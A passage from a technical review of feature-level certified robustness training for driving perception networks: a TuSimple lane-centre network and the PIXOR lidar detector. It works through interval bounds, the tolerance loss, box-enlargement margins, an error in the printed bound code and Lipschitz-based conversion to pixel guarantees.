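In fact, no perturbation of this size can break the tolerance. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged here, so p = z₁ + 5z₂, and its true range is [6.4, 7.6]. The interval rules give a wider range because they bound h₁ and h₂ independently. The method is IBP that starts at an inner layer, not symbolic bound propagation. Cheng calls the bounds "symbolic" and the loss a "symbolic loss", but the paper computes the bounds only in what it calls the "boxed domain", which is plain interval arithmetic.

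Plain intervals are a common choice for training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading certified training methods. Cheng accepts that more precise bounds exist and argues that a smaller κ can compensate for the imprecision of plain intervals. A smaller κ reduces the loss, but it also shrinks the set of perturbations the proof covers. In the example, plain intervals prove the tolerance for any κ up to 0.07, while exact bounds would prove it up to about 0.117.

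### The average of two endpoint errors

Cheng defines the penalty using the parts of [L, U] that lie outside the tolerance interval, of which there can be zero, one or two. For each part, the loss adds the distance from the part's midpoint to the tolerance interval.

If the output bounds are [−2, 5.5] and the tolerance interval is [−1, 4], the parts of the output bounds outside the tolerance interval are [−2, −1] and [4, 5.5]. Their midpoints, −1.5 and 4.75, are 0.5 and 0.75 away from the tolerance interval, and these distances add up to 1.25.

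The same number comes from the tolerance errors of the two endpoints. The lower bound is 1 too low and the upper bound is 1.5 too high, and the average of 1 and 1.5 is 1.25. Cheng proves that this always works:

robust loss = ½ (e(L, y) + e(U, y)).

If only one endpoint of [L, U] is outside the tolerance interval, the part of [L, U] that sticks out starts at the edge of that interval, so the midpoint of this part is half as far from the edge as the endpoint is. If all of [L, U] lies on one side, its midpoint's distance from the tolerance interval is the average of its endpoints' distances. For example, with bounds of [5.5, 9] and the same tolerance, the midpoint is 7.25 and the loss is 3.25, the average of 1.5 and 5. A program therefore only needs to apply the tolerance error twice, once to each endpoint. As before, the training loss squares this value, sums over the outputs and averages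 over the examples.

The formula also shows what the loss rewards. Let c be the midpoint of the output bounds and r half their width.

| Position of the bounds | Robust loss | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends inside the tolerance | 0 | nothing |
| One end outside | (\|c − y\| + r − δ)/2 | moving or narrowing the bounds |
| Ends outside on opposite sides | r − δ | only narrowing them |
| Both ends outside on the same side | \|c − y\| − δ | only moving them |

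The example with a loss of 1.25 belongs in the third row, with r = 3.75 and δ = 2.5. Shifting those bounds slightly towards the label would not change the loss.

A worst-case loss would instead use the largest tolerance error anywhere in [L, U], which always occurs at an endpoint and equals |c − y| + r − δ whenever that is positive. For the bounds [−2, 5.5] it is 1.5, compared with a robust loss of 1.25. When only one endpoint is outside the tolerance, the robust loss is half the worst-case loss. Cheng's robust loss is therefore not an upper bound on the worst-case error, although twice its value is. The two losses are zero in exactly the same cases, which is all the guarantee requires.

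In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) train classifiers with a loss that always includes both the position and the size of the output set. They also replace intervals with zonotopes, sets that track shared variables as affine arithmetic does. For the small network above, a zonotope would give the exact range [6.4, 7.6] because both ReLUs are stable.

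### Why κ rises last

The robust loss reduces to mean squared error when δ and κ are both 0. When δ is positive and κ is still 0, L and U both equal the prediction, and the robust loss becomes the tolerance loss. Cheng recommends training first with mean squared error, then with the tolerance loss, and finally with a κ that grows from 0.

The table suggests a reason for leaving κ until last. If κ is large from the start, the bounds of many examples will stick out on both sides of the tolerance interval. The loss then rewards a network for narrowing its bounds but not for moving them towards the label, and the easiest way to narrow them is to ignore the features. A network that already predicts well has only to keep its bounds inside the tolerance, which it does if

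|c − y| + r ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ must therefore cover both the prediction error and the effect of the perturbation. If δ is 10 pixels and the midpoint of the bounds is 4 pixels from the label, the bounds may extend up to 6 pixels to either side of the midpoint.

### What a loss of zero proves

Mean squared error reaches zero only if every prediction equals its label exactly. Noisy labels can make this impossible. Suppose the training data contain the same image twice, with labels of 600 and 610. The best single prediction, 605, has a squared error of 25 on each copy. With a tolerance δ of 10, every prediction between 600 and 610 has zero loss on both. Perturbation makes the tolerance even more necessary, because with δ = 0 the network would have to output the exact label for every feature vector in the perturbed set. Cheng (2020) adapts the method to a lidar detector in *Safety-Aware Hardening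 of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* and calls zero loss "almost impossible" to demonstrate with standard loss functions.

The guarantee applies when the robust loss on the training set is zero. Let z be the features of a training example with label y, and z′ the features of any new input x′ at the same layer. Then

if |z′ᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ κ for every i, then |f(x′) − y| ≤ δ.

The training loss is an average of squares, so it is zero only if every term is zero. In that case, L and U lie inside the tolerance interval for every training example. Since [L, U] contains the output for every feature vector within κ of z, it contains f(x′), so f(x′) also lies inside the tolerance interval. This argument applies to each training example separately, so the guarantee holds around any example whose own loss is zero, even if the total loss is positive.

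Zero loss on the whole training set may be impossible even with a tolerance. If the features of two examples differ by at most 2κ in every value, some feature vector is within κ of both. The output there must satisfy both tolerances, which it cannot do if the labels are more than 2δ apart. Later layers cannot fix this, so either the earlier layers must separate the two examples or κ must shrink. Cheng's 2019 paper mentions, while discussing interval precision, that the loss never approaches zero in practice.

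Certificates normally cover only the examples checked, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out. Cheng's guarantee extends to an unseen input, but only if each of its feature values is within κ of the corresponding value for a single training example. Cheng acknowledges that this is not enough to assure quality on data far from the training set. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee ensures only that the output is close to the training example's label, which may be wrong for the new image.

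A system could check the condition while driving by comparing each new feature vector with all the stored ones. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes a more compact monitor. It computes bounds on the neurons in a later layer for each training example under a feature perturbation of up to κ, and stores only the lowest and highest bound for each neuron. If a new input gives any of these neurons a value outside its stored range, no training example has features within κ of the input's, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee may also fail to apply when every value is within its range. For instance, if two training examples give the monitored neurons the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), the stored ranges also admit (0, 1), which may be far from both.

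### Finding the lane centre in TuSimple images

Cheng tested the training method on TuSimple, a public dataset. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as footage of US highways with two to four lanes, filmed in good weather at 1280 by 720 pixels, with 3,626 annotated training frames. The network had to output a single number, the horizontal position of the centre of the car's own lane at a fixed height in the image.

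A script created the labels from the annotated lane markings. It looked for two neighbouring markings, one in the left half of the image and one in the right, and averaged their positions. It skipped images without such a pair. Cheng duplicated the images whose lane centre was at least 100 pixels from the middle, to give rare situations more weight. The images were then cropped to remove most of the sky, shrunk to 320 by 128 pixels and converted to greyscale, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1.

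Cheng trained 20 baseline networks from different random seeds for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. Cheng then trained the six best for ten more epochs with the robust loss, setting δ to 10 pixels and κ to 0.01 at a fully connected layer. Cheng reports that average performance stayed similar but gives no figures.

Cheng compared robustness by attacking each network with the fast gradient sign method before and after the extra training. This attack computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Cheng started from images that the network predicted perfectly, looked for the smallest ε that moved the output by 80 pixels, and treated two values of ε as roughly equal if they differed by less than 0.05, which is about 6 of the 255 grey levels on the scale from −1 to 1.

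In models 1 and 6, a large share of the images needed a larger ε after robust training, but in model 2 the values before and after were mostly similar. Cheng describes the results as promising but preliminary and calls for tests on more datasets and with other choices of δ, κ and layer.

Even the gains in models 1 and 6 may not come from the perturbed features. The robust networks trained for 40 epochs in total and the baselines for 30, and Cheng does not mention training the baselines for ten more epochs with mean squared error. The experiment also lacked a control trained for ten more epochs with the tolerance loss and κ = 0, so it cannot separate the effect of the interval bounds from that of the tolerance.

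The attack is also a weak test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against ever using the fast gradient sign method as the only attack, since it was not designed to measure robustness and some defences stop it without stopping stronger attacks. The smallest ε at which the method succeeds is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation. For example, it might need an ε of 0.1 on one network and 0.2 on another, even though an iterative attack could break both at 0.05.

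The attack's objective also matters. The tolerance loss has zero gradient inside the tolerance, so an attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in there. Cheng does not state which objective the attack used.

The 80-pixel threshold is eight times the 10-pixel tolerance, so the attack did not test the property that the training was meant to secure. A network whose output moves by 50 pixels counts as having resisted the attack, even though that movement exceeds the tolerance.

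A certified score would have tested that property directly. For each labelled test image, one interval pass from the chosen layer shows whether L and U are both within 10 pixels of the label. This works for any network, whether or not its training loss reached zero. TuSimple has more than 2,700 test frames, and counting how many pass before and after the extra training would have shown whether the robust loss tightened the bounds on new images. Cheng reports neither this count nor the final value of the robust loss on the training images.

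## Feature-level training of a lidar vehicle detector

A detector has thousands of outputs, compared with the lane-centre network's one, and most of them describe places where there is no object. In 2020, Cheng adapted feature-level training to *PIXOR* (Yang, Luo and Urtasun, 2019), a detector that finds vehicles in lidar scans in real time. The adapted version limits the guarantee to an area near the car, gives that area its own head, and replaces NMS with a procedure that enlarges a box instead of deleting competing boxes.

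### Seven numbers per cell

PIXOR works on a map of the scene seen from above. On KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes with labelled vehicles, Yang and colleagues use an area that reaches 70 metres ahead and 40 metres to either side, divided into squares of 0.1 metres. The input records which height slices above each square contain laser points, and how strongly the surfaces there reflect. The backbone reduces this map of 800 by 700 squares to 200 by 175 cells, each 0.4 metres wide. For every cell, the head outputs seven numbers:

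p, cos θ, sin θ, dx, dy, log w, log l.

The score p, a sigmoid output, estimates whether a vehicle covers the cell. The other six numbers give the heading θ of the vehicle's box, the offset (dx, dy) from the cell to the vehicle's centre, and the logarithms of its width and length. PIXOR has no anchors, so a simple formula turns these numbers into a box. PIXOR ignores height, on the assumption that all vehicles stand on the same ground.

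A car of 1.8 by 4 metres covers about 45 cells, and each cell predicts its own box for the car. The simplest form of training treats every cell inside a labelled vehicle as a positive example and every other cell as a negative one. The score loss covers all cells, while the geometry loss covers only the positive ones. At run time, PIXOR applies the usual score threshold and NMS.

The grid has 35,000 cells with seven outputs each, or 245,000 in total, so IBP needs far less computation here than back-substitution. The head is also short, with only five convolutions between the backbone's features and the outputs, so intervals that start at those features pass through few layers that could widen them.

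### A stricter standard near the car

Cheng begins with a safety specification that divides the scene by how critical each part is, based on what the car's other components can do. For example, a car that needs 25 metres to stop depends on reliable detection at least that far ahead. Ordinary training is enough outside the critical area, but within it the detector must meet separate requirements for robustness, box quality and missed vehicles, all demonstrated on the training set.

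PIXOR's results support this division. On KITTI's validation scans, Yang and colleagues measured an average precision of 87.7% for cars within 30 metres, 60.1% between 30 and 50 metres, and 21.6% between 50 and 70 metres, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.7. Distant vehicles return few laser points, and they observe that the boxes become inaccurate at that range. Requiring zero loss over the whole grid would therefore be hopeless, but requiring it near the sensor is at least conceivable.

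The hardened network has one backbone and two heads. The ordinary head detects vehicles in the non-critical area, and a new head, trained with the robust loss, detects them in the critical area. The backbone stays frozen during robust training, so the ordinary head still receives the features it was trained on and its performance does not change.

Freezing the backbone also prevents the detector from gaining robustness merely by rescaling its features. The perturbation size κ is an absolute number, and if the backbone weren't frozen, training could multiply the features by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten. The predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of κ would have only a tenth of its former effect on them.

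### Bounds on scores and boxes

The robust loss computes output bounds from perturbed features, as in the lane network. The penalty depends on whether the cell contains a vehicle. The detector reports a box when the box's score exceeds τ.

| Output | Cell with a vehicle | Cell without a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Score p | Lower bound below τ | Upper bound above τ |
| Heading, offset and size | Either bound outside the tolerance around the label | Nothing |

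Suppose τ is 0.5 and the bounds on a cell's score are [0.44, 0.71]. If the cell contains a vehicle, the lower bound is 0.06 too low, so some perturbation might make the detector miss the vehicle. If the cell is empty, the upper bound is 0.21 too high. Only one bound matters in each case, because a vehicle's score cannot be too high and an empty cell's score cannot be too low. Both bounds matter for a box value, as they did for the lane centre, because it can be either too high or too low.

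The printed definitions differ from this scheme in two places. Definition 1 gives the distance between a prediction and its tolerance interval, but the formula is not zero for predictions inside the interval. As written, it would penalise acceptable predictions, and a loss of zero would no longer have the meaning that the proof relies on. The PyTorch version does return zero for these predictions, so the mistake seems confined to the formula. Definitions 2 and 3, unlike the accompanying text, also apply the geometry penalty to empty cells, which have no true box to match. Multiplying the penalty by the cell's label, which is 1 for a vehicle and 0 otherwise, fixes this.

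With these corrections, zero loss gives the guarantee that Cheng states as Lemma 2. Let z be the features of a training scan whose robust loss is zero, and let z′ be the features of any other scan at the same layer. If |z′ᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ κ for every i, then in the critical area of the new scan

- every cell that lies inside a vehicle in the training scan has a score of at least τ, and its box values are within their tolerances of the training labels;
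- every other cell has a score of at most τ.

The proof is the one for the lane network, applied to each output.

With a convolutional head, the guarantee for an output cell requires a new scan to match a training scan only in the patch of the feature map that the cell depends on. If κ is applied at the backbone's last feature map, five 3 by 3 convolutions connect each output cell to a patch of 11 by 11 cells, or 4.4 metres across. Different cells can match different training scans, so the vehicles need not all be in the same places as in one training scan. Away from the edges of the map, the matching patch may even come from another position, because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere. But the backbone's map has 96 channels, so a match still requires 11,616 values to agree to within κ.

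### From tolerances to a safety margin

A motion planner, which chooses the car's path, needs a guarantee that the box around a detected vehicle covers all of it. A small error in heading, size or position can leave a corner outside the box. Cheng's Lemma 1 converts the tolerances for these errors into a margin by which to enlarge the box so that it covers the whole vehicle.

Take a predicted box of length l and width w. Let α be the largest possible heading error, δₛ the tolerance on the logarithm of each size, and δ꜀ the tolerance on each coordinate of the centre. With logarithms to base 10, the true vehicle is at most 10^δₛ times as long and as wide as the box. Call these largest dimensions a and b. A rectangle of a by b, turned by an angle α relative to the predicted box, extends a cos α + b sin α along the box's length and a sin α + b cos α across its width. Its centre can also be displaced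 by up to √2 δ꜀ in any direction. The box therefore needs an extra

½(a cos α + b sin α − l) + √2 δ꜀ at each end, and

½(a sin α + b cos α − w) + √2 δ꜀ on each side.

The factor ½ appears because the two opposite edges share the enlargement.

For a box 6 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, with a heading error of up to 10°, δₛ = 0.01 and δ꜀ = 0.1 metres, a is 6.140 and b is 2.558. The margins are as follows.

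| Cause | At each end | On each side |
|---|---|---|
| Heading and size | 0.245 m | 0.543 m |
| Displaced centre | 0.141 m | 0.141 m |
| Total | 0.387 m | 0.684 m |

The enlarged box measures 6.77 by 3.87 metres. It covers 75% more ground than the original and is wider than a typical motorway lane.

Most of the extra width comes from the heading, because the ends of a long vehicle swing sideways when it turns. Without heading error, the size tolerance would add only 0.03 metres on each side. The network outputs cos θ and sin θ instead of the angle, and a heading error of 10° corresponds to a tolerance of about 0.12 on the cosine and sine. A tolerance of 0.01 on both limits the heading error to about 0.8° and reduces the heading and size term for the width from 0.54 to 0.07 metres.

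In the example, the required length grows with the heading error only up to about 23°, where the tangent of the angle equals b/a. For larger tolerances, the margin must use the largest required length over all permitted angles, which may not occur at the end of the range. The result also depends on the base of the logarithm. If the network uses natural logarithms, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a size error of 1% instead of 2.3%, and the heading and size terms become 0.20 and 0.52 metres.

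### Enlarging the box that NMS would keep

Lemma 2 applies to the raw outputs of the cells, but the planner receives only the boxes that remain after post-processing. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) ranks boxes by score, and a high score does not mean that a box covers the vehicle well. NMS can therefore delete a box for which the guarantee holds and keep one for which it doesn't.

Suppose a car extends from 10 to 14 metres ahead. A cell with a guarantee predicts a box from 9.9 to 14.1 metres with a score of 0.80. A cell without a guarantee predicts a box of the same width from 10.8 to 14.6 metres with a score of 0.85. Their IoU is 3.3/4.7, or 0.70, so ordinary NMS treats them as duplicates and deletes the guaranteed cell's box. The nearest 0.8 metres of the car then lie outside the reported box, and the planner may treat them as free space.

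This could not happen if the robust loss were zero in every cell that could produce a competing box, because every box above the threshold would then be within tolerance. But a detector usually has cells without a guarantee. Yang and colleagues raised the average precision from 71.1% to 74.5% by ignoring cells near a vehicle's outline during training. They ignored the cells between two copies of the true box, scaled by 0.3 and 1.2. On the car of 1.8 by 4 metres, this leaves about 4 of the 45 cells as positive examples. If robust training used the same rule, its loss would not constrain the other 41, any of which might have the highest score. Competing boxes can also come from the ordinary head when a vehicle straddles the edge of the critical area.

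Cheng replaces NMS with non-max-inclusion. Like NMS, this starts from the highest-scoring box, but it enlarges that box until it contains the overlapping boxes that NMS would have deleted. In the example, the result runs from 9.9 to 14.6 metres and covers the whole car. The guarantee still holds because the merged box contains the guaranteed box and therefore everything inside it. It is safest to add the margin from Lemma 1 to each box before merging. If the boxes have different headings, a margin added after merging points in a different direction and may miss a corner.

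Non-max-inclusion makes the box larger. Cheng reports that merging up to 20 boxes made the result up to 60% wider and 30% longer. A car 1.8 metres wide could then be reported as 2.9 metres wide, which might make the planner brake for a parked car that it could safely pass. Non-max-inclusion also can't recover a vehicle for which no cell scores above the threshold, so it depends on the score part of Lemma 2.

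### An error in the printed code

Cheng's paper includes PyTorch code for the robust head. The code passes the lower bounds of the features through the last layers to get the lower bounds of the outputs, and does the same with the upper bounds. This is correct only if all the weights are non-negative, because multiplying by a negative weight turns a lower bound into an upper bound and vice versa.

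An output with weights (1, −1) and two inputs that each range over [0, 1] has a true range of [−1, 1]. The code computes a lower bound of 0 − 0 = 0 and an upper bound of 1 − 1 = 0, so its bounds imply that the output is constant. With a single weight of −1, the code would return a lower bound of 0, which is greater than its upper bound of −1.

In effect, the code runs the last layers on two feature maps, one with every value at its lowest and one with every value at its highest. Both maps are in the set of inputs that the layers should be able to handle, so the two results lie within the true range of the output and enclose it only by coincidence. This tests the network at two points, as a weak attack would, and a loss of zero at those points proves nothing about the other inputs in the set.

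The error can be large. In PIXOR's head, each output of the final convolution is a weighted sum of 3 × 3 × 96 = 864 features. If every feature can move by κ, the correct half-width of the output interval is κ times the sum of the absolute weights. The code instead computes κ times the sum of the signed weights, in which positive and negative weights largely cancel. For independent, normally distributed weights with a mean of zero, the magnitude of the signed sum averages about 1/29 of the sum of the absolute weights.

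The repair takes a few lines of code, which should apply the centre-and-radius rule from Gowal and colleagues to each convolution after the chosen layer. In the example, both inputs have a centre of 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, so the output has a centre of 0 and a radius of 1, which gives bounds of [−1, 1]. A comment in the printed code mentions a ReLU, but the code doesn't apply one, so anyone repairing it should also check that the bounds are computed for the same layers that the deployed head uses.

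A simple test would have caught the mistake by running the head on random feature maps within κ and checking whether any output falls outside its computed interval. The lemma is unaffected because its proof assumes correct bounds, but any claim that a particular trained network satisfies it has to be recomputed with correct bounds.

### The trial on KITTI

Cheng tried the method on KITTI with an unofficial version of PIXOR. Huang and Liu wrote this version for the University of Toronto's self-driving team and call it an "ongoing attempt" in *Bird's Eye View Object Detection Algorithm for self-driving Cars*. The trial used κ = 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.01. For some models, the robust loss was zero before robust training began.

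This shows that the loss can run on an existing detector, but not that robust training helps. When the loss is zero, its gradient is also zero, so further training with it changes nothing. Measuring an effect would require a κ large enough for the ordinary models to fail.

The initial zeros may also come partly from the code. Suppose the perturbation enters only at the final convolution and the prediction equals the label exactly, which is the easiest case. Correct bounds then stay within the tolerance only if

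0.001 × (sum of absolute weights) ≤ 0.01.

The absolute values of the 864 weights for each geometry output must therefore add up to at most 10, an average of about 0.012 per weight. An ordinarily trained head may or may not meet this limit. If the printed code produced the reported losses, those losses don't show whether it does, because the code would have tested only the signed sum of the weights, which is much smaller.

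Narrow intervals alone cannot explain a zero loss on the geometry outputs, which also requires the clean predictions to lie within 0.01 of their labels. If the offsets are in metres, the predictions for every positive cell in the critical area must be accurate to within a centimetre in each direction. An ordinary detector could perhaps achieve this on a few memorised scans, but it would be surprising on a large training set.

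Yang and colleagues rescale each geometry target to a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training set, so a tolerance of 0.01 on a rescaled output is a hundredth of that output's standard deviation. Applying Lemma 1 requires first multiplying the tolerance by the standard deviation, which differs between the heading, offset and size outputs. The same 0.01 can therefore lead to quite different margins in metres.

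### Later work on covering the whole object

Three later papers co-authored by Cheng still aim to cover the whole object, but none bounds the network's outputs under perturbation. Only *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) cites the 2020 paper, and it objects that the earlier paper gives no logical derivation of how non-max-inclusion contributes to the safety goal. The objection is fair for the system as a whole. It is easy to prove that a merged box contains the boxes it replaces, but a safety argument must also show that the training scans represent the road and that the labels match the real vehicles.

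Cheng and colleagues work through such an argument for a camera-based pedestrian detector. They measure how much each predicted box in the training data would have to grow to cover its label, then enlarge every box at run time by the largest factors (1.9 for width and 1.2 for height in their illustration), without retraining the network. They also translate the argument into logic and check it with a theorem prover. The proof fails until they add a previously unstated premise, that each label covers the actual pedestrian. Lemma 2 needs the same premise, because its tolerances are distances from labels. The proof also assumes that whatever holds on the training data holds in operation, an assumption they call extremely strong.

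Measured factors depend on the data, so Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, derived one that doesn't. Suppose that the IoU between a predicted and a true box is always at least t, and that both boxes are upright rectangles. Then enlarging the predicted box around its centre by a factor of

k = (2 − t)/t

always covers the true one, and no smaller factor does. In the worst case, the predicted box has the right height and shares one vertical edge with the true box, but has only a fraction t of its width. For a true width of 1, the half-width of the prediction is t/2, and it must grow by the missing 1 − t to reach the far edge. Dividing t/2 + 1 − t by t/2 gives k.

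The authors compared this factor with measurements from a YOLOv5 detector on simulated street scenes. These are the results for the width of cars.

| Minimum IoU | Proven factor | Largest measured factor | Average measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

At the common IoU threshold of 0.5, the proven factor triples both the length and width of the box, although the average car needed only 8% more width. Separate tolerances on heading, size and position require less enlargement because they also limit the kind of error. In the earlier example, Lemma 1 enlarged the box by a factor of 1.13 in length and 1.55 in width, even with a generous heading tolerance of 10°. The IoU formula does not cover that example because it excludes rotated boxes. Schuster and colleagues leave 3D detection to future work.

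They also point out that planners already keep some distance from every box. A buffer of X metres on each side reduces the required factor by 2X/W, where W is the greatest width at which the object can appear. A large car seen diagonally can appear 7.43 metres wide, so a half-metre buffer lowers the factor only from 3 to 2.87. If the IoU is at least 0.9, a buffer of about 0.82 metres is enough without enlargement. The margin from Lemma 1 could be shared with the planner in the same way, and this would be simpler because the margin is already in metres.

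In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) require a predicted box to cover the object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. They add a penalty of 1 − IoGT to the usual training loss, where IoGT is the area or volume that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by that of the true box. A prediction that contains the true box and is twice as large has an IoU of 0.5 but an IoGT of 1. The usual loss is still necessary because a huge box right in front of the car would satisfy the safety requirement but keep the car from moving.

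They trained a camera-based 3D detector from scratch for 20 epochs on a small part of nuScenes, another public driving dataset, with a weight of 0.2 on the safety term. Accuracy rose more slowly than with the usual loss alone but reached a similar level, and the safety score was much higher. Both were measured on unperturbed images, so they provide no evidence about robustness.

The safety term of Liao and colleagues is one-sided, whereas the robust loss for PIXOR penalises a box that is 10 centimetres too long as heavily as one that is 10 centimetres too short, even though only the short box leaves part of the vehicle uncovered. A robust loss could tolerate larger errors when a box is too large than when it is too small. The output intervals could then extend further towards larger boxes without adding to the loss, and the same network could reach zero loss at a larger κ.

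## What a guarantee on features says about the input

Zero robust loss on a training example proves that the output stays within tolerance as long as no feature moves by more than κ. But sensor noise and attackers change the input, and the features change as a result. To get a guarantee about pixels, split the detector into a backbone g and a head h. The feature-level proof covers h. It remains to show that

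|g(x)ᵢ − g(x₀)ᵢ| ≤ κ for every i and every x within ε of x₀.

A guarantee on features can be extended to the input either by propagating the pixel intervals through the backbone and checking how wide they become, or by bounding how much the backbone can amplify a change in the input. Cheng's two papers do neither, so their guarantees cover only changes to the features.

### Propagating ε through the backbone

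IBP gives an interval for every feature, and the condition holds if each interval stays within κ of the clean value. In a deep backbone, this may require a tiny ε. For example, if a backbone has ten layers of 100 neurons and each layer is a random rotation, IBP widens the intervals about eightfold per layer, so a κ of 0.01 allows an ε of about 10⁻¹¹. But rotations preserve Euclidean length, so no feature can move by more than √100 = 10 times ε, and an ε of 0.001, about a hundred million times larger, would have been safe.

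Real backbones are not stacks of rotations, but Mao and colleagues found that training methods without IBP barely tighten the IBP bounds. Training the whole network with IBP, starting from the pixels, would tighten them, but feature-level training is meant to avoid that. CROWN usually gives tighter bounds but needs one back-substitution per feature, and PIXOR's backbone outputs 3.36 million features (96 channels on 35,000 cells).

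Once the feature intervals are available, comparing them with κ is of little use. Some features move much less than others, so keeping a separate interval for each feature gives tighter bounds for the head. The result is an ordinary certificate that starts at the input and does not depend on κ.

### Dividing κ by a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant of the backbone is a number L such that, for any two inputs, the largest change in a feature is at most L times the largest change in a pixel. A pixel change of ε then moves no feature by more than Lε, so the guarantee on features holds for

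ε = κ/L.

If L is 50 and κ is 0.01, ε is 0.0002. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is a twentieth of a grey level. The same L works for every image, so the conversion takes no extra computation per image.

L depends on the norms used to measure changes in the input and the output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines it for any pair of norms. Here both norms are the largest single change, but many published estimates use Euclidean length. Noise of ε on each of n pixels can have a Euclidean length of ε√n, so a Euclidean constant L₂ gives a guarantee only up to ε = κ/(L₂√n). For the lane network's input of 320 by 128 pixels, √n is about 202, and an L₂ of 50 gives an ε of about one millionth.

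*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants. This is a valid upper bound but a loose one, because the change that one layer amplifies most is rarely the change that the previous layer produces. The same paper measures the looseness on small networks with two inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true constant.

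| Layers | Product of layer constants | Largest amplification found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 |

For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the product was 4.5 million, while the largest amplification found was 108. If this network were a backbone and κ were 0.01, the product would certify a Euclidean radius of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Even the exact constant would certify at most about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

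Residual connections also make the product grow quickly. Luo and colleagues give the rule that the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, so a block that adds a correction with constant 1 to its input has a bound of 2. Twenty such blocks in a row have a bound of 2²⁰, about a million.

The product bound is never tighter than IBP when changes are measured per pixel and per feature. Suppose two neurons in one layer can move by ε and 10ε, and the next layer weights them by 3 and 0.1. IBP bounds the output's movement by 3ε + ε = 4ε. The product bound multiplies the first layer's largest amplification, 10, by the sum of the second layer's weights, 3.1, and gives 31ε.

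A local Lipschitz constant covers only inputs near x₀ and can be much smaller than the global constant. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) ignores neurons that stay at zero throughout the perturbation set and reduces the slope it assumes for others. On one test image, this raised the certified Euclidean radius of a digit classifier from 0.00051 to 0.052. For a classifier of small colour images, the radius rose from 0.00039 to 0.0042, but the smallest successful attack had a length of 2.6, about 600 times the certified radius. For a single image and radius, the computation took 16 seconds for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 52 minutes for the larger VGG-16.

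A local constant L(ε) grows with the radius ε, so the conversion becomes a search for the largest ε with ε·L(ε) ≤ κ. Computing L(ε) also requires finding which neurons can become active near x₀, which means propagating bounds through the backbone. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) combines local constants with bound propagation by computing the region each layer can reach and using it to refine the slopes for the next estimate.

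An L that is too small invalidates the proof. The 2018 paper gives max-pooling a constant of 1, but the 2021 paper shows that the Euclidean constant is larger if the pooling windows overlap, and equals 2 for 3-by-3 windows that move two pixels at a time. AlexNet has three such layers, so a product that counts each as 1 can be too small by a factor of 8, and the resulting ε too large by the same factor. In the maximum norm, which measures the largest single change, the constant is 1 even when the windows overlap.

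### What an inner layer gains and loses

Starting the proof near the output avoids the extra computation and loose bounds that come with a deep backbone, but a proof about pixels still has to cover the backbone. Cheng also argues that feature-level perturbation can cover changes, such as image distortion, that are hard to describe pixel by pixel.

When an image with a sharp vertical edge between black and white shifts sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change from 0 to 1. The smallest noise set that contains the shifted image has ε = 1, so it contains every possible image. But the average over an 8 by 8 window that contains the edge changes by only 1/8.

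The argument is even stronger for lidar. Most of PIXOR's input values are 0 or 1, depending on whether a small volume contains a laser point. If a lone point moves a centimetre across a boundary, one value falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. Noise with an ε of 0.01 excludes this change but includes grids that no scanner can produce.

Cheng reports no measurements of how far features move under such changes. Small movement is also desirable only if the correct answer stays the same. Shifting a road image by 30 pixels moves the lane centre by 30 pixels. If the original image is a training example with zero loss at a tolerance of 10 pixels, and the shifted image's features stay within κ of the original's, the prediction for the shifted image is provably wrong by at least 20 pixels.

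The feature box also contains points that no image produces. Features depend on the same pixels, so they change together. A brightness change, for example, traces a curve through feature space, but the box has one dimension per feature. If the chosen layer ends in a ReLU, a feature at zero gets the interval [−κ, κ], although it can never be negative. Raising the lower bound to zero fixes that case, but most impossible combinations of feature values are harder to exclude. They don't invalidate a completed proof, but they can prevent a proof from succeeding, and training has to make the head robust to them.

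The guarantee is also tied to the training examples, and κ has no physical unit. An ε of 1/255 is one grey level in an 8-bit image for any network, but a κ of 0.01 could be a negligible fraction of one feature's range and the whole range of another. Cheng's κ values of 0.01 for the lane network and 0.001 for PIXOR therefore do not show which test was stricter.

### Gaining robustness by rescaling

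Because κ has no unit, training can reduce the loss without making the detector more robust, by multiplying every feature by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c. PIXOR's frozen backbone is meant to prevent this rescaling.

In the small network from the section on the tolerance-based loss, the features were 2 and 1, and a κ of 0.1 gave output bounds of [6, 8]. The tolerance interval was [5.7, 7.7], so the upper bound was too high. With c = 10, the features become 20 and 10, and the bounds shrink to [6.9, 7.1]. The robust loss falls to zero, although the network's output is unchanged for every image.

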